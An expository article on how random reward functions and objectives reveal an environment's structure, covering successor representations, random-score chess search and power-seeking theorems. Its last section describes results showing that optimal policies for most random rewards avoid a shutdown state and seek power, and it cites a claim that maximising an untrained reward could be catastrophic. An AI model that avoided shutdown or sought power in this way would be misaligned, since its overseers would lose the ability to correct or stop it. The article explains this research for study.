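# Why randomly generated objectives carry information about an environment's structure

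## What does it mean for a random objective to carry information?

A random objective is a reward function, prediction target or set of labels chosen at random, without regard to the task or its environment. Machine learning researchers give such objectives to agents and networks for purposes such as getting an agent to explore or keeping it from doing needless damage. The results often reflect regularities in the environment, even though the objective itself contains none.

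A maze shows how a random objective can carry information about an environment's structure. Suppose each cell of a maze on a square grid holds a prize whose size is set by throwing dice. The prizes alone give no clue to where the walls are, since the same throws could have come up for any other maze of the same size. But the walls affect how much an agent starting in each cell could collect if it moved as well as possible and later prizes counted for less. These totals tend to be similar for two neighbouring cells with an open passage between them, because an agent in one can step into the other. If a wall separates the cells, their totals can be very different, because the agent has to walk around it. When each cell is shaded by its total, many of the walls therefore appear as sharp edges.

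Foster and Dayan (2002), in *Structure in the Space of Value Functions*, used almost the same setup, with a single goal cell in place of the scattered prizes. Their three mazes had between 96 and 256 cells, any of which could be the goal, and the agent lost one unit of reward for each move until it reached the goal. When they moved the goal, the numbers inside each part of the maze changed considerably, but the jumps across the barriers stayed in the same places. They then used a statistical procedure to group the cells from these numbers alone, without their coordinates. In a two-room maze, the numbers from two goals were enough to divide the cells sensibly into four regions, though the division was worse when the goals were close together.

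In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning by Composing Solutions of Automatically Identified Subtasks*, Drummond (2011) found the same edges in a simulated robot's route-finding and traced them to the extra distance around each wall. In one example, the edges were visible after about 3,000 exploratory steps, while learning the problem well took about 200,000. Drummond located these features "in the system's interaction with the world" rather than in the world itself. This description also fits the random prizes, because the walls show up only when something has to move among them.

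### Agents, rewards and networks

The usual framework for such problems is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), a standard textbook, formalises it with the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of the possible states of the world, the agent's actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and numerical rewards. "Markov" means that these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the present state and action. In the maze, the states are the cells, the actions are steps north, south, east and west, and the rewards are the prizes. The walls appear only in the transition probabilities, as moves with probability zero.

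A policy is a rule that picks an action, or gives odds for each action, in every state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1:

value = expected total of R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. The optimal value is the value under the best policy. Suppose the only reward is a prize of 10, which ends the run, and γ is 0.9. A cell one step from the prize is worth 10. A cell next to the prize but separated from it by a wall, so that the walk takes ten steps, is worth 10 × 0.9⁹, or about 3.9. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts, so a cell's value reflects only the walls immediately around it.

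A state's value can differ from its immediate reward even on an open grid. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto use a five-by-five example in which trying to step off the grid gives a reward of −1. One cell gives a reward of 10 and then sends the agent to a spot by the edge. For an agent that moves at random, with γ at 0.9, that cell has a value of only 8.8, because the agent will probably bump into the edge soon afterwards. Another cell gives a reward of 5, sends the agent somewhere better, and has a value of 5.3. Their opening chapter, *Introduction*, explains that reward measures what is good immediately, while value also takes into account the states that are likely to follow. Because the environment's layout affects which states those are, it also affects value.

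Most problems of interest have far too many states for a table of values, so researchers use neural networks instead. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to the results. The weights are random before training. Gradient descent trains the network by measuring its error on some examples, calculating how a tiny change in each weight would alter that error, adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeating this many times.

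Even an untrained network maps the same image to the same numbers every time, which makes it a convenient source of random objectives. One can freeze it and use its outputs as rewards, or as targets for another network to copy.

### The puzzle stated exactly

E denotes the environment, which consists of states, actions and transitions but no rewards. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses the established name for this, a controlled Markov process, meaning an MDP without its reward function and discount factor. R denotes the random objective, which is drawn independently of E. The mutual information between two things is the number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. Because R is independent of E, I(R; E) = 0.

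Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use a slightly stricter condition in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They call a reward function "uninformed" when it has zero mutual information with the environment and the true reward jointly, where the true reward expresses what the designer wants. Their example is a reward model, a network that scores outcomes, with random starting weights and no human feedback. The policy that maximises such a reward still has to suit the environment, because a route that collects a lot of reward in one maze may run into a wall in another.

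What researchers look at in practice is a result f(R, E), such as a value, a plan or a prediction error. The independence of R and E puts no limit on how heavily f(R, E) depends on E. If R and E together determine the result, and somebody has kept a record of R, the amount of information is exact:

I(R, f(R, E); E) = H(f(R, E) | R)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the result that remains once R is known. Observing the result converts all of that uncertainty into information about E.

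Suppose R and E are independent fair coin flips, and f records whether they match. Neither R nor f alone gives any information about E, but together they determine it. The maze is easier to read, because the edges along the walls are visible even without the list of prizes. How much of E one can recover without R varies from case to case.

Richens and colleagues place a related fact beside two older ones. Planning takes a model of the world and a goal and produces a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a policy and a model and works back to the goal. They proved that, for an agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, the policy and the goals together yield an approximate model of the transitions. The goals have to reach past the next step. If every goal concerns only the state that comes immediately after the agent's first action, even perfect choices place no useful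 bound on the transition probabilities. (Their goals are queries picked for the purpose, where a random objective leaves the picking to chance.)

A network's internal features can also serve as f(R, E). *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* studies networks that learn to predict the long-run totals of several random rewards.

That 2022 paper proves that, under simplifying assumptions, the features converge to a limit that depends on both the random draws and the environment's transition structure.

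The information in these values comes from the maze, because computing them requires either walking through it or having a map of it.

R must also depend on what the agent encounters. *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this a design rule, because a random reward that ignores the observation is noise and does not help exploration. In the maze, suppose that every step gives a reward of 1 or 0 on a fresh coin toss, wherever the agent stands, and that the run never ends. The expected reward is 0.5 per step, so with γ = 0.9 every cell of every maze is worth 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 5, and the values carry no information about the walls.

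### Imitating, pursuing and preserving

Researchers use random objectives in three ways. The first is imitation, in which a network learns to copy or predict a random target. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) introduced one such method, random network distillation, in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. A predictor network learns by gradient descent to reproduce the outputs of a frozen random network on the observations an agent has collected. The remaining error, rather than the copied outputs, is useful because it measures novelty.

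In pursuit, the agent tries to collect the random reward, and what matters is where it goes. The method in *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* draws a random vector at the start of each trajectory, uses it to define a new random reward function, and adds that reward to the task's own. The policy receives the vector as an input, so the agent can behave differently for different random rewards.

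Attainable utility preservation, described in *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), keeps the agent's original task and adds a penalty for actions that change how well it could achieve a set of random goals. The penalty is based on the difference between the value of acting and the value of doing nothing, measured under those goals. The agent never has to carry out any of them.

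### Where the information could come from

In the maze, the environment's dynamics carry the information. They determine which states lead to which others, and therefore which observations are common and which are rare. The same explanation does not necessarily apply in every case.

The architecture of a random target may itself carry information, or at least assumptions that happen to suit the environment. A frozen random network and a lookup table that assigns an unrelated random number to every possible image are both random, and neither draws on the environment. But the network computes its output from the image through weighted sums, so its design affects which images get similar outputs, whereas in the table a one-pixel change gives a completely new number. Input scaling also matters, so Burda and colleagues normalise observations before feeding them to the target network. Its frozen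 weights cannot adjust to the data, and without normalisation its outputs may hardly vary from one input to another.

The remaining carrier of information is what the learner already knows, including whatever its design builds in. Language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text, are the clearest example. A common way to improve one at mathematics is to reward the answers it writes that a checking program accepts. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, replaced the checker with coin tosses that don't depend on the question, the answer or anything earlier in training. They proved that such a reward carries no information about which answers are correct, because the probabilities of the possible training runs are the same whichever checker defines correctness. Like the coin-toss payout in the maze, this reward cannot be the source of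 any useful information.

Yet the starting model matters. Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints of one language model on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, and the later checkpoint improved more on average. Since the answers and rewards were identical, the difference must come from the checkpoints themselves. They add that the wording of the prompt also matters, because it can draw out abilities the model already has.

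Identifying what carries the information in a given case therefore requires changing one thing at a time. If the walls move and the prizes stay the same, any change in the values comes from the dynamics. Replacing the random network with one of a different design, or with a lookup table, while keeping the data and the learner fixed tests whether the target's architecture carries information. Changing only the learner, as Mao and colleagues did, tests for prior knowledge. A single result may respond to more than one of these changes, in which case we also need to determine how much each contributes.

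### Structure and worth

In an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, the transitions carry information about how the world works (its structure), and the reward carries information about what is good in it (its worth). Sutton and Barto describe the reward as the designer's way of telling the agent what to achieve, and warn against using it to convey how. A value depends on both structure and worth. If the reward is random, the value doesn't reflect anyone's wishes, but it still depends on the layout of the world, along with the particular reward that was drawn.

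An uninformed reward R is independent of the environment E and the true reward taken together, so someone who already has a full description of E learns nothing more about the true reward from f(R, E). The condition that they already know E matters because people arrange their surroundings to suit themselves, so E can contain traces of what they want. Turner and colleagues mention a method by Shah and colleagues that uses the preferences implicit in the state in which an agent finds its environment. A random objective might respond to such traces, but only as it would to any other structure in the environment, since nothing would identify them as preferences.

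Marklund and colleagues give an informal example of how information about the world's structure can be separate from information about what is valuable. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there. They expect a superintelligent robot that maximises an untrained reward network to be catastrophic, because it would do everything in its power to bring about whatever happens to score highly, which may look nothing like the world people know. Neither robot has any information about what people want, and only the second has information about how the world works.

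A safety method that relies on random goals uses an uninformed proxy, which is a measure that stands in for what people care about but is designed without any information about what that is. The justification for such a proxy has to depend on the environment's structure. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a factory robot. Spilled paint interferes with many goals that involve a clean floor, and damaged equipment interferes with many goals that involve making things. They argue that the correct goal, whatever it is, is among those affected. The argument holds only if the optimal values of a wide range of rewards rise and fall together. Random draws can be used to test whether this happens in a given environment, but not to establish that people's actual goals fall within that range.

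## Why do the values of random rewards show how states are connected?

When an agent follows a fixed policy, how similar the values of two states are, on average across random rewards, depends only on the discount factor and on where the agent tends to go from each state. We can therefore calculate this similarity before drawing any rewards.

### From rewards to values

Once the policy is fixed, each state has a definite probability of leading to each other state. Let P be the table of these probabilities, with a row for each present state and a column for each next state, and let r be the list of rewards, one per state. If the reward of the starting state counts in full, the list of values is

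V = r + γPr + γ²P²r + γ³P³r + …

The first term is the reward in the agent's starting state. In the second, Pr averages the rewards of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, and γ discounts that average by one step. P² contains the probabilities of being in each state two steps later, so the third term is the discounted average reward after two steps, and later terms follow the same pattern. The series has a finite sum because an average can't exceed the largest reward and the powers of γ shrink towards zero.

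Everything after the first term equals γP times the whole series. Therefore V = r + γPV, which is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy. Subtracting γPV from both sides gives (I − γP)V = r, where I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere). Inverting the matrix gives the form that Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023) use in *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning*:

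V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r

The matrix M = (I − γP)⁻¹ is the successor representation. Dayan (1993) introduced it in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, arguing that how much a learner should generalise from one state to another depends on how similar their successors are. Mathematicians already knew a closely related matrix, the "fundamental matrix" of a Markov chain, as *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out.

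*Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (Blier, Tallec and Ollivier, 2021) lists several equivalent readings of M. The entry in row s and column j is the expected number of visits to j by an agent starting in s, with later visits discounted. It is also the value of s when j has a reward of 1 and every other state has a reward of 0. A third reading is the sum, over all paths from s to j, of each path's probability multiplied by γ once for each step. A row of M therefore contains the expected discounted visits to every state from one starting state, and a column contains the values of all states for one goal.

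The rewards enter only at the end, in V = Mr, and M stays the same no matter how we draw them.

### The difference between two values

The values of two states s and s′ differ by

V(s) − V(s′) = Σⱼ [M(s, j) − M(s′, j)] r(j)

Suppose each state's reward is an independent draw with mean zero and variance σ². Squaring the sum produces a product for every pair of rewards. The products of two different rewards average to zero because the draws are independent, which leaves only the squares:

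E[(V(s) − V(s′))²] = σ² Σⱼ [M(s, j) − M(s′, j)]²

The sum on the right is the squared distance between row s and row s′ of M. Two states therefore get similar values from most random rewards if the agent visits the same states after leaving them, equally often and equally soon. The mean reward doesn't have to be zero, as long as it is the same for every state. Every row of M adds up to 1/(1 − γ), so a common mean shifts all values by the same amount and cancels in the difference.

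Two states can be close together on a map but have rows that are far apart. *Eigenoption Discovery through the Deep Successor Representation* (2017) gives an example in which state A is closer to C than to B in a straight line, but walls make B much quicker to reach, so A's successor representation is more similar to B's than to C's. *Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* (2019) measures the distance between states by comparing their successor features, and computes it for a random walk through several rooms, with γ = 0.98. For the same spatial distance, two states are further apart on this measure if they are in different rooms, because a random walk rarely leaves the room it starts in.

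Here, though, states are "connected" if they lead to similar futures. Two one-way entrances to the same hall can have nearly identical rows, even if no route leads from one entrance to the other, because both lead to the same later states.

### Four states in two rooms

A small example, which is an original calculation rather than a published result, illustrates the size of the effect. States A1 and A2 form one room, and B1 and B2 form another. At each step, the agent has a 0.475 chance of moving to each state in its own room (including the one it is in) and a 0.025 chance of moving to each state in the other room, so it changes rooms on 5% of steps. The discount factor is 0.9 and the rewards have variance 1.

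An agent that starts in A1 can expect 4.32 discounted visits to A1 (including the current one), 3.32 to A2, and 1.18 to each state in room B. The row for A2 has the first two numbers swapped, so the squared distance between the two rows is 1² + 1² = 2. The row for B1 is 1.18, 1.18, 4.32, 3.32, and its squared distance from the row for A1 is 28.7.

The expected squared difference in value is therefore 2 within a room and 28.7 across rooms. For the raw rewards it is 2 in both cases, because they are independent draws with variance 1. Taking square roots gives a typical difference in value of 1.4 between states in the same room and 5.4 between states in different rooms.

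The within-room figure is no larger than for raw rewards because A1 and A2 have the same probabilities of moving to each state at the next step. Later rewards therefore contribute equally to both values, which differ only because the two states' own rewards differ.

Some draws of random rewards give values that distinguish the rooms much more clearly than others. Rewards of 1, 0, −1 and 0 for A1, A2, B1 and B2 give values of 3.13, 2.13, −3.13 and −2.13, which clearly separate the rooms. Rewards of 1, −1, 1 and −1 cancel within each room, so the values equal the rewards and do not distinguish the rooms.

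If the rewards stay the same but the agent moves to each of the four states with probability 0.25, the rows for A1 and B1 become as similar as those for A1 and A2, and the expected squared difference falls to 2 for every pair.

### Why slow patterns dominate

There is another way to see why the rooms stand out. Suppose P is symmetric, meaning that a move from s to s′ is as likely as a move from s′ to s. One can then build any list of rewards out of patterns that keep their shape when multiplied by P. These patterns are the eigenvectors of P. Multiplying one of them by P only rescales it, by a factor λ called its eigenvalue. For such a pattern u,

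Mu = u + γλu + γ²λ²u + … = u / (1 − γλ)

Because P is symmetric, we can choose the patterns at right angles to each other. Independent random rewards then contain each pattern in an amount with the same variance, σ². In the values, the variance for a pattern with eigenvalue λ becomes σ²/(1 − γλ)², so the transitions determine which patterns grow.

The two-room example has four patterns. One has the same value in all four states and has eigenvalue 1. Another is +1 in room A and −1 in room B, with eigenvalue 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The other two each contrast the states within one room and have eigenvalue 0. With γ = 0.9, the variances become 100, 27.7, 1 and 1. The pattern with variance 100 raises or lowers all the values together, so it doesn't affect the differences between states. The contrast between the rooms accounts for 93% of the remaining variance.

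A pattern with a large eigenvalue takes a long time to mix away. After ten steps, an agent that started in room A still has a 67% chance of being there, so the difference between the rooms keeps affecting the value for many steps. A difference within a room disappears after one step. A pattern's variance can also shrink. If two states swap at every step, the difference between them has an eigenvalue of −1, and its variance falls to 1/1.9², or 0.28, because the agent collects both rewards in turn whichever state it starts in.

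The discount factor controls how strongly the rooms show up. For the same four states:

| γ | Variance of the common level | Variance of the contrast between rooms | Squared difference within a room | Squared difference across rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.3 | 2 | 4.3 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 27.7 | 2 | 28.7 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 84.2 | 2 | 85.2 |

At γ = 0, the values equal the rewards. As γ approaches 1, the squared difference across rooms levels off at 101, while the level shared by all states grows without limit. Anyone looking for structure at a high discount factor should therefore subtract the average value first.

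*Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* proposes that grid cells, neurons involved in navigation, compute the same eigendecomposition on the brain's map of places, partly because it helps divide an enclosure along its natural boundaries. In the four-state example, the sign of the second pattern divides the states in this way.

### How many random rewards are enough?

A single reward can be misleading. If the rewards in the example follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), about one draw in five gives A1 and B1 values that are closer together than the typical 1.4 for two states in the same room. Averaging the squared differences over several rewards corrects for this.

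If the rewards are Gaussian, the difference V(s) − V(s′) is also Gaussian, with mean zero and some variance D. Its square has mean D and variance 2D², so the average of the square over h independent rewards has a standard deviation of √(2/h) times its mean. That is 63% of the mean at h = 5 and 26% at h = 30.

With 30 rewards, the estimate is 28.7 give or take 7.4 for two states in different rooms, and 2 give or take 0.5 for two states in the same room. Five rewards are usually enough to tell the rooms apart, since the chance that the average for states in different rooms falls below 2 is about one in 300. Smaller differences take more rewards to detect. Sampling noise also matters for attainable utility preservation, which relies on a limited set of auxiliary rewards.

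Larger environments have many pairs of states, and the estimate could be wrong for any of them. According to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, however, random projections can preserve all the distances among a set of points at once, even when they describe each point with far fewer numbers. A state's values under h random rewards are such a projection of the state's row of M, because each value is the inner product of that row with one random vector (the sum of the products of matching entries).

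Johnson and Lindenstrauss published the lemma in 1984. They needed it for a theorem about extending functions, as Matoušek recounts in *On variants of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma*. He states that any n points can be mapped into k dimensions so that every distance changes by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, provided that k is at least a constant times (log n)/ε². This bound doesn't depend on the original dimension. The proof uses a random projection, which has only a very small probability of changing the distance between a given pair of points by a factor outside this range. These probabilities add up to less than 1 over all pairs, so there is a chance that every distance stays within the range.

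Dasgupta and Gupta (2002), in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, give explicit numbers. For squared distances, it is enough that

k ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

With ε = 0.5, which keeps every squared distance accurate to within 50%, the formula gives 443 rewards for 10,000 states and 664 for a million. A hundredfold increase in the number of states adds only 221 rewards. For four states the formula gives 67, which is useless because four rewards, one in each state, would reveal M exactly. At this value of k, the proof gives a single projection only a 1/n chance of preserving every distance, so the draw has to be repeated until one succeeds. Someone who gets only one draw would need more rewards for the same assurance.

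The rewards don't have to be Gaussian. Matoušek credits Achlioptas with showing that entries of +1 or −1, chosen by coin toss, also work. Very sparse random vectors are less reliable, because they often miss a difference that is concentrated in a few entries.

A single goal in a randomly chosen state is the extreme case. The average squared difference in value between s and s′ is then the average for independent rewards of variance 1, divided by the number of states. But if the futures of s and s′ differ in only a few states, most goals give s and s′ the same value. In the four-state example, a goal in B1 or B2 gives A1 and A2 the same value.

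Recovering the main patterns can be easier than preserving every distance. Le Lan and colleagues bound the expected error of using the values of Gaussian rewards to estimate the leading singular vectors of M, the patterns that M stretches most. The error depends on how sharply the stretching factors drop after the last pattern of interest. In the two-room example the factors are 10, 5.26, 1 and 1, so the first two patterns are relatively easy to find and any third would be arbitrary. A few rewards may also be enough for learned features. In the 30-state simulations in *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning* (Tang and Munos, 2023), eight seemed to suffice.

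### With and without a record of the rewards

If the random rewards are known, they and their values determine every transition probability under the policy, not only distances. With as many random Gaussian rewards as states, the rewards form the columns of a square matrix R, and their values form the matrix MR. R is invertible with probability 1, so multiplying MR on the right by R⁻¹ gives M, and the transition matrix is then P = (I − M⁻¹)/γ.

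Without the record, an observer can still see how the values of different states vary together. If the rewards are independent, the covariance matrix of the values is σ²MMᵀ, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. If P is also symmetric and the observer knows γ and σ², they can find M by taking a matrix square root.

If P is not symmetric, some information about it may be impossible to recover from the values. Consider three states in a ring, with an agent that always moves clockwise. Reversing its direction swaps M and Mᵀ, and for this ring MMᵀ and MᵀM are equal. Under Gaussian rewards, the values therefore have the same distribution in both directions, so one cannot tell the directions apart from any number of draws unless one knows the rewards.

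### Where the result stops holding

The formula for the difference between two values assumes independent rewards. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (Lyle and Rowland, 2021) studies features trained on random rewards and derives a more general covariance, MΣMᵀ, where Σ is the covariance of the rewards themselves. Correlations in Σ can hide structure or make it appear where there is none. In the two-room example, if A1 always has the same reward as B1, and A2 the same as B2, the rewards never differ between the rooms. The transitions then have no difference to amplify, and A1 and B1 always have equal values. If the rewards are instead alike within each room, the values will also be alike within each room, even when every move is equally likely.

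The eigenvalue formula also requires a symmetric P. The clockwise ring has complex eigenvalues, so its patterns do not correspond to simple high and low regions. The distance formula still applies. With γ = 0.9, it gives an expected squared difference of 0.74 between the values of any two states, compared with 2 for the raw rewards. The difference is smaller for values because the agent visits all three states in turn.

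Asymmetry is normal in physical movement. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, points out that when velocity is part of the state, the agent would have to reverse its velocity with a single action to undo a step. Such environments require the singular vectors of M, which in general differ from the eigenvectors of P.

Everything so far also depends on the policy, because P combines the environment's layout with the agent's behavior. *Predictive representations* (2024) illustrates how the same state can have different successor representations under a random policy and an optimal one. If the agent never goes through a certain door under its policy, the values would be the same if that door were a wall.

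Ollivier asks which features are most worth storing in advance when the reward is unknown and the agent may improve its policy only slightly for each reward, staying close to a reference policy. The answer is the same for dense Gaussian rewards, a single random goal, and rewards scattered over random places. In deterministic environments, the best features describe long-range variations in reward when γ is close to 1, consistent with the patterns that dominate the values. When γ is close to 0, the best features describe short-range variations, because the agent then has to compare the immediate rewards of the actions available in a single state.

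Fully optimal values break the calculation. Their Bellman equation contains a maximum over the agent's actions:

V*(s) = r(s) + γ maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′)

Here the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Each reward still has a best policy with its own M, and V* = Mr still holds for that policy. But M now depends on r, so the products of different rewards no longer cancel on average. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) notes that the new policy can't easily be obtained from the old matrix. Storing the optimal values for every goal doesn't solve the problem either. According to Blier and colleagues, these values contain no information on how to optimise a mixture of goals, whereas the columns of M for a fixed policy add up.

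If the agent in the two-room example can move from any state to any other at will, the best continuation is the same everywhere. Then V*(s) − V*(s′) = r(s) − r(s′), and the expected squared difference across rooms is 2 instead of 28.7. Values differed so much between the rooms earlier because the agent went through the door only by chance. An agent that can choose to go through it every time has no reason to value one room more than the other.

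Walls that force a detour affect optimal values. In a deterministic maze with no negative prizes, an agent that can get from s to s′ in k steps can go there and then act optimally, so V*(s) is at least γᵏ times V*(s′). With γ = 0.9, two neighbouring cells with an open passage between them must have values within about 11% of each other. If a wall separates them, their values can differ more, though some arrangements of prizes will still give both cells the same value.

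## Why do optimal plans for random goals share a pattern, and when does the pattern vanish?

An agent that plans optimally for a random goal tends to choose actions that keep many outcomes possible. The environment determines which actions do this, so many unrelated goals can lead to the same first step. An experiment with a chess program shows this effect.

### Random numbers in place of chess knowledge

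A conventional chess program looks ahead a fixed number of moves and scores each position it reaches. It then works backwards, assuming each side will choose its best move. Programmers call this procedure minimax. The scores normally reflect some knowledge of chess, such as which pieces are left on the board.

Beal and Smith (1994) used random numbers as the scores. A program that looked only one move ahead played at random, but its play rapidly became stronger as it looked further ahead, even though the scores had nothing to do with chess.

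One possible explanation is that a deeper search sees more checkmates. Levene and Fenner report in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees* (2001) that Beal and Smith controlled for this by letting the shallower program recognise finished games as far ahead as the deeper one.

The better explanation is the number of moves available to each side. Suppose the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and high scores are good for the program. If the program looks ahead to the opponent's reply, it rates each of its moves by the lowest score among the replies, because it expects the opponent to choose that one. With m replies, the lowest score is 1/(m + 1) on average, which is 0.25 for 3 replies and 0.048 for 20. The program therefore tends to choose moves that leave the opponent few replies. If one move leaves 3 replies and another leaves 20, the program picks the second only when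 the lowest of all 23 scores is among the first move's 3 replies. Each score is equally likely to be the lowest, so the program picks the move that leaves 3 replies with probability 20/23, or 87%.

If the program looks one move further, the number of moves it will have also affects the expected score. Suppose two moves each leave the opponent ten replies. The one that gives the program 30 moves after every reply has an expected score of 0.91, while the one that gives it only 10 has an expected score of 0.75. Chess players call the number of available moves mobility, and they generally want more of it than their opponent has. The rules of chess determine how many moves follow each position, and the highest or lowest of a set of random numbers is a crude measure of the set's size.

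With one-move lookahead, each move has exactly one random score, so there is nothing to count and every move is equally likely.

### Does more choice mean better play?

One move dominates another if, at every later turn within the search, it gives the opponent no more choices and the program no fewer. Levene and Fenner's main theorem is that the program is at least as likely to choose the dominating move as the other, and strictly more likely if the number of choices differs at any of those turns. The proof assumes that all positions at the same depth after a given first move have the same number of continuations, which is roughly like replacing the actual counts with averages.

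In one example, move A leaves the opponent two replies, each followed by three moves for the program. Move B leaves three replies, each followed by two moves. Move A dominates, and with finely graded scores the program chooses it about 75% of the time.

When neither move dominates, the choice can depend on how the random numbers are drawn. Levene and Fenner change the example so that move B leaves the opponent only one reply, still followed by two moves. B now restricts the opponent more, while A gives the program more choice later. The program slightly favours A if the only possible scores are 1 and 2, but favours B if there are three or more possible scores.

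The theorem does not establish that the favoured moves are good. Levene and Fenner need a further "mobility assumption" for that, which says that a move is better the more it restricts the opponent and the less it restricts the player who makes it. They consider this reasonable for chess and Othello, and cite Hartmann's analysis of grandmaster games, which found a strong correlation between having more choices and winning. But Hartmann's analysis summarised individual moves, and Levene and Fenner only conjecture that keeping a mobility advantage over several consecutive moves is also associated with winning.

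Levene and Fenner need a stronger assumption to explain why searching deeper helps. Every move must be either good or bad, and a deeper search must reveal much more choice for the program after good moves and much more choice for the opponent after bad ones. Under this assumption, and with enough possible scores, a program that looks at least two moves (one for each side) further ahead than its opponent wins more than half of the games that are not drawn. They leave open whether a single extra move is enough. Their result is a plausible explanation of Beal and Smith's experiment, but it assumes the link between mobility and strength.

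If every position had the same number of moves, the program would be equally likely to choose any first move, no matter how far ahead it looked.

### One agent, many rewards

A single agent in a Markov decision process has no opponent to restrict, but it still benefits from having more to choose from. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this into a set of theorems. They define the power of a state as the agent's average optimal value there over a distribution of reward functions, with two adjustments:

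power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward of the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In a terminal state, which the agent can never leave, it collects the same reward forever, so its power is 1/2. If it can either stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there, it chooses the better of two rewards, and its power is 2/3. If it can visit the second state but has to come straight back, the choice helps only on every other step. Its power is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

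Two states can differ greatly in power only if moving from one to the other is hard to reverse. If the agent can move between them in one step in either direction, their power differs by at most 1 − γ for rewards between 0 and 1.

Power is an average, so it depends on the distribution of rewards. If only the terminal state ever has a reward, the terminal state has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore avoid relying on any one distribution by taking an arbitrary reward function and considering every way of reassigning its rewards among the states.

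Suppose an agent can go left or right and cannot return. Everything it could do on the left has a counterpart on the right, where it also has other options. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of the states on the left with those of their counterparts makes right better. Repeating the swap restores the original rewards, so the swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one. For any starting set of rewards, each way of assigning those rewards to states that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so right is favoured at least as often as left.

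Real environments seldom match so exactly. The requirement is easier to meet when the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, because then only the states and cycles it can end up in matter. Turner and colleagues use this to reason about shutdown, which designers often represent as a single terminal state. If an agent can settle in several other states instead, most reassignments of any reward function make avoiding shutdown optimal. In Pac-Man, for example, escaping a nearby ghost is optimal for most reward functions, though few of them resemble the game's own scoring.

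"Most" here means at least half. In an appendix to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli raise this bound to three quarters for a small environment with a shutdown state and three other states in which the agent can stay. The tendency is stronger when there are more alternatives to shutdown, because more swaps are possible.

A state can have high power even if most goals don't favour it, because power is a mean and a few rewards with very high values can raise it. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which going to the more powerful state is a detour for most reward functions.

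### Sixteen outcomes against one

The strength of the tendency depends on what the random goal refers to. Turner has illustrated this with an agent that flips pixels on a screen, and a small variant makes the counting easy. The screen has four pixels, and the agent takes ten steps. At each step it can flip one pixel or do nothing. If it flips the first pixel on the first step, the screen freezes and its later actions have no effect. The agent can see whether the screen is frozen.

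Suppose only the final screen matters. Freezing leads to one ending, while leaving the screen alone on the first step keeps all 16 patterns reachable. If each of the 17 endings has an independent random utility, each is equally likely to be the best. Freezing is therefore optimal for 1/17 of goals, and leaving the screen alone is optimal for the other 16/17, or 94%.

Other kinds of goal give very different results in the same environment:

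| What the random utility depends on | Outcomes after freezing | Outcomes after leaving the screen alone | Share of goals that favour leaving it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next screen only | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| The final screen | 1 | 16 | 16/17 |
| The whole sequence of screens | 1 | 1,953,125 | All but about one in two million |
| The whole sequence of actions and screens | 1,953,125 | 1,953,125 | 1/2 |

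The large number is 5⁹ because the agent has five options at each of the nine remaining steps. Each series of choices produces a different sequence of screens unless the screen is frozen, in which case they all produce the same sequence.

An agent whose goal depends only on the next screen needs to plan only one step ahead. The same is true in a Markov decision process with a discount factor γ of 0.

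The pattern vanishes in the last row of the table, where each action-observation history (a list of everything the agent did and saw) has its own random utility. An agent with a frozen screen can still press buttons in 5⁹ different orders, so freezing the screen and leaving it alone lead to equally many histories. Swapping the utilities of these two sets of histories turns every goal that favours freezing into one that favours leaving the screen alone, and vice versa, so neither first step has an advantage. The best plan is whichever series of button presses was assigned the highest utility, and Turner expects the resulting behaviour to "look like random twitching".

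In the opening maze, a reward based on a fresh coin toss carried no information because it didn't depend on where the agent stood. Utilities over complete histories have the opposite problem, because they can assign different values to two plans even when choosing between them makes no difference to the world. Random goals show a common pattern only if many plans lead to the same outcome, or if different actions lead to unequal numbers of outcomes. Freezing the screen makes nearly two million plans produce the same sequence of screens, which creates the pattern seen across random goals.

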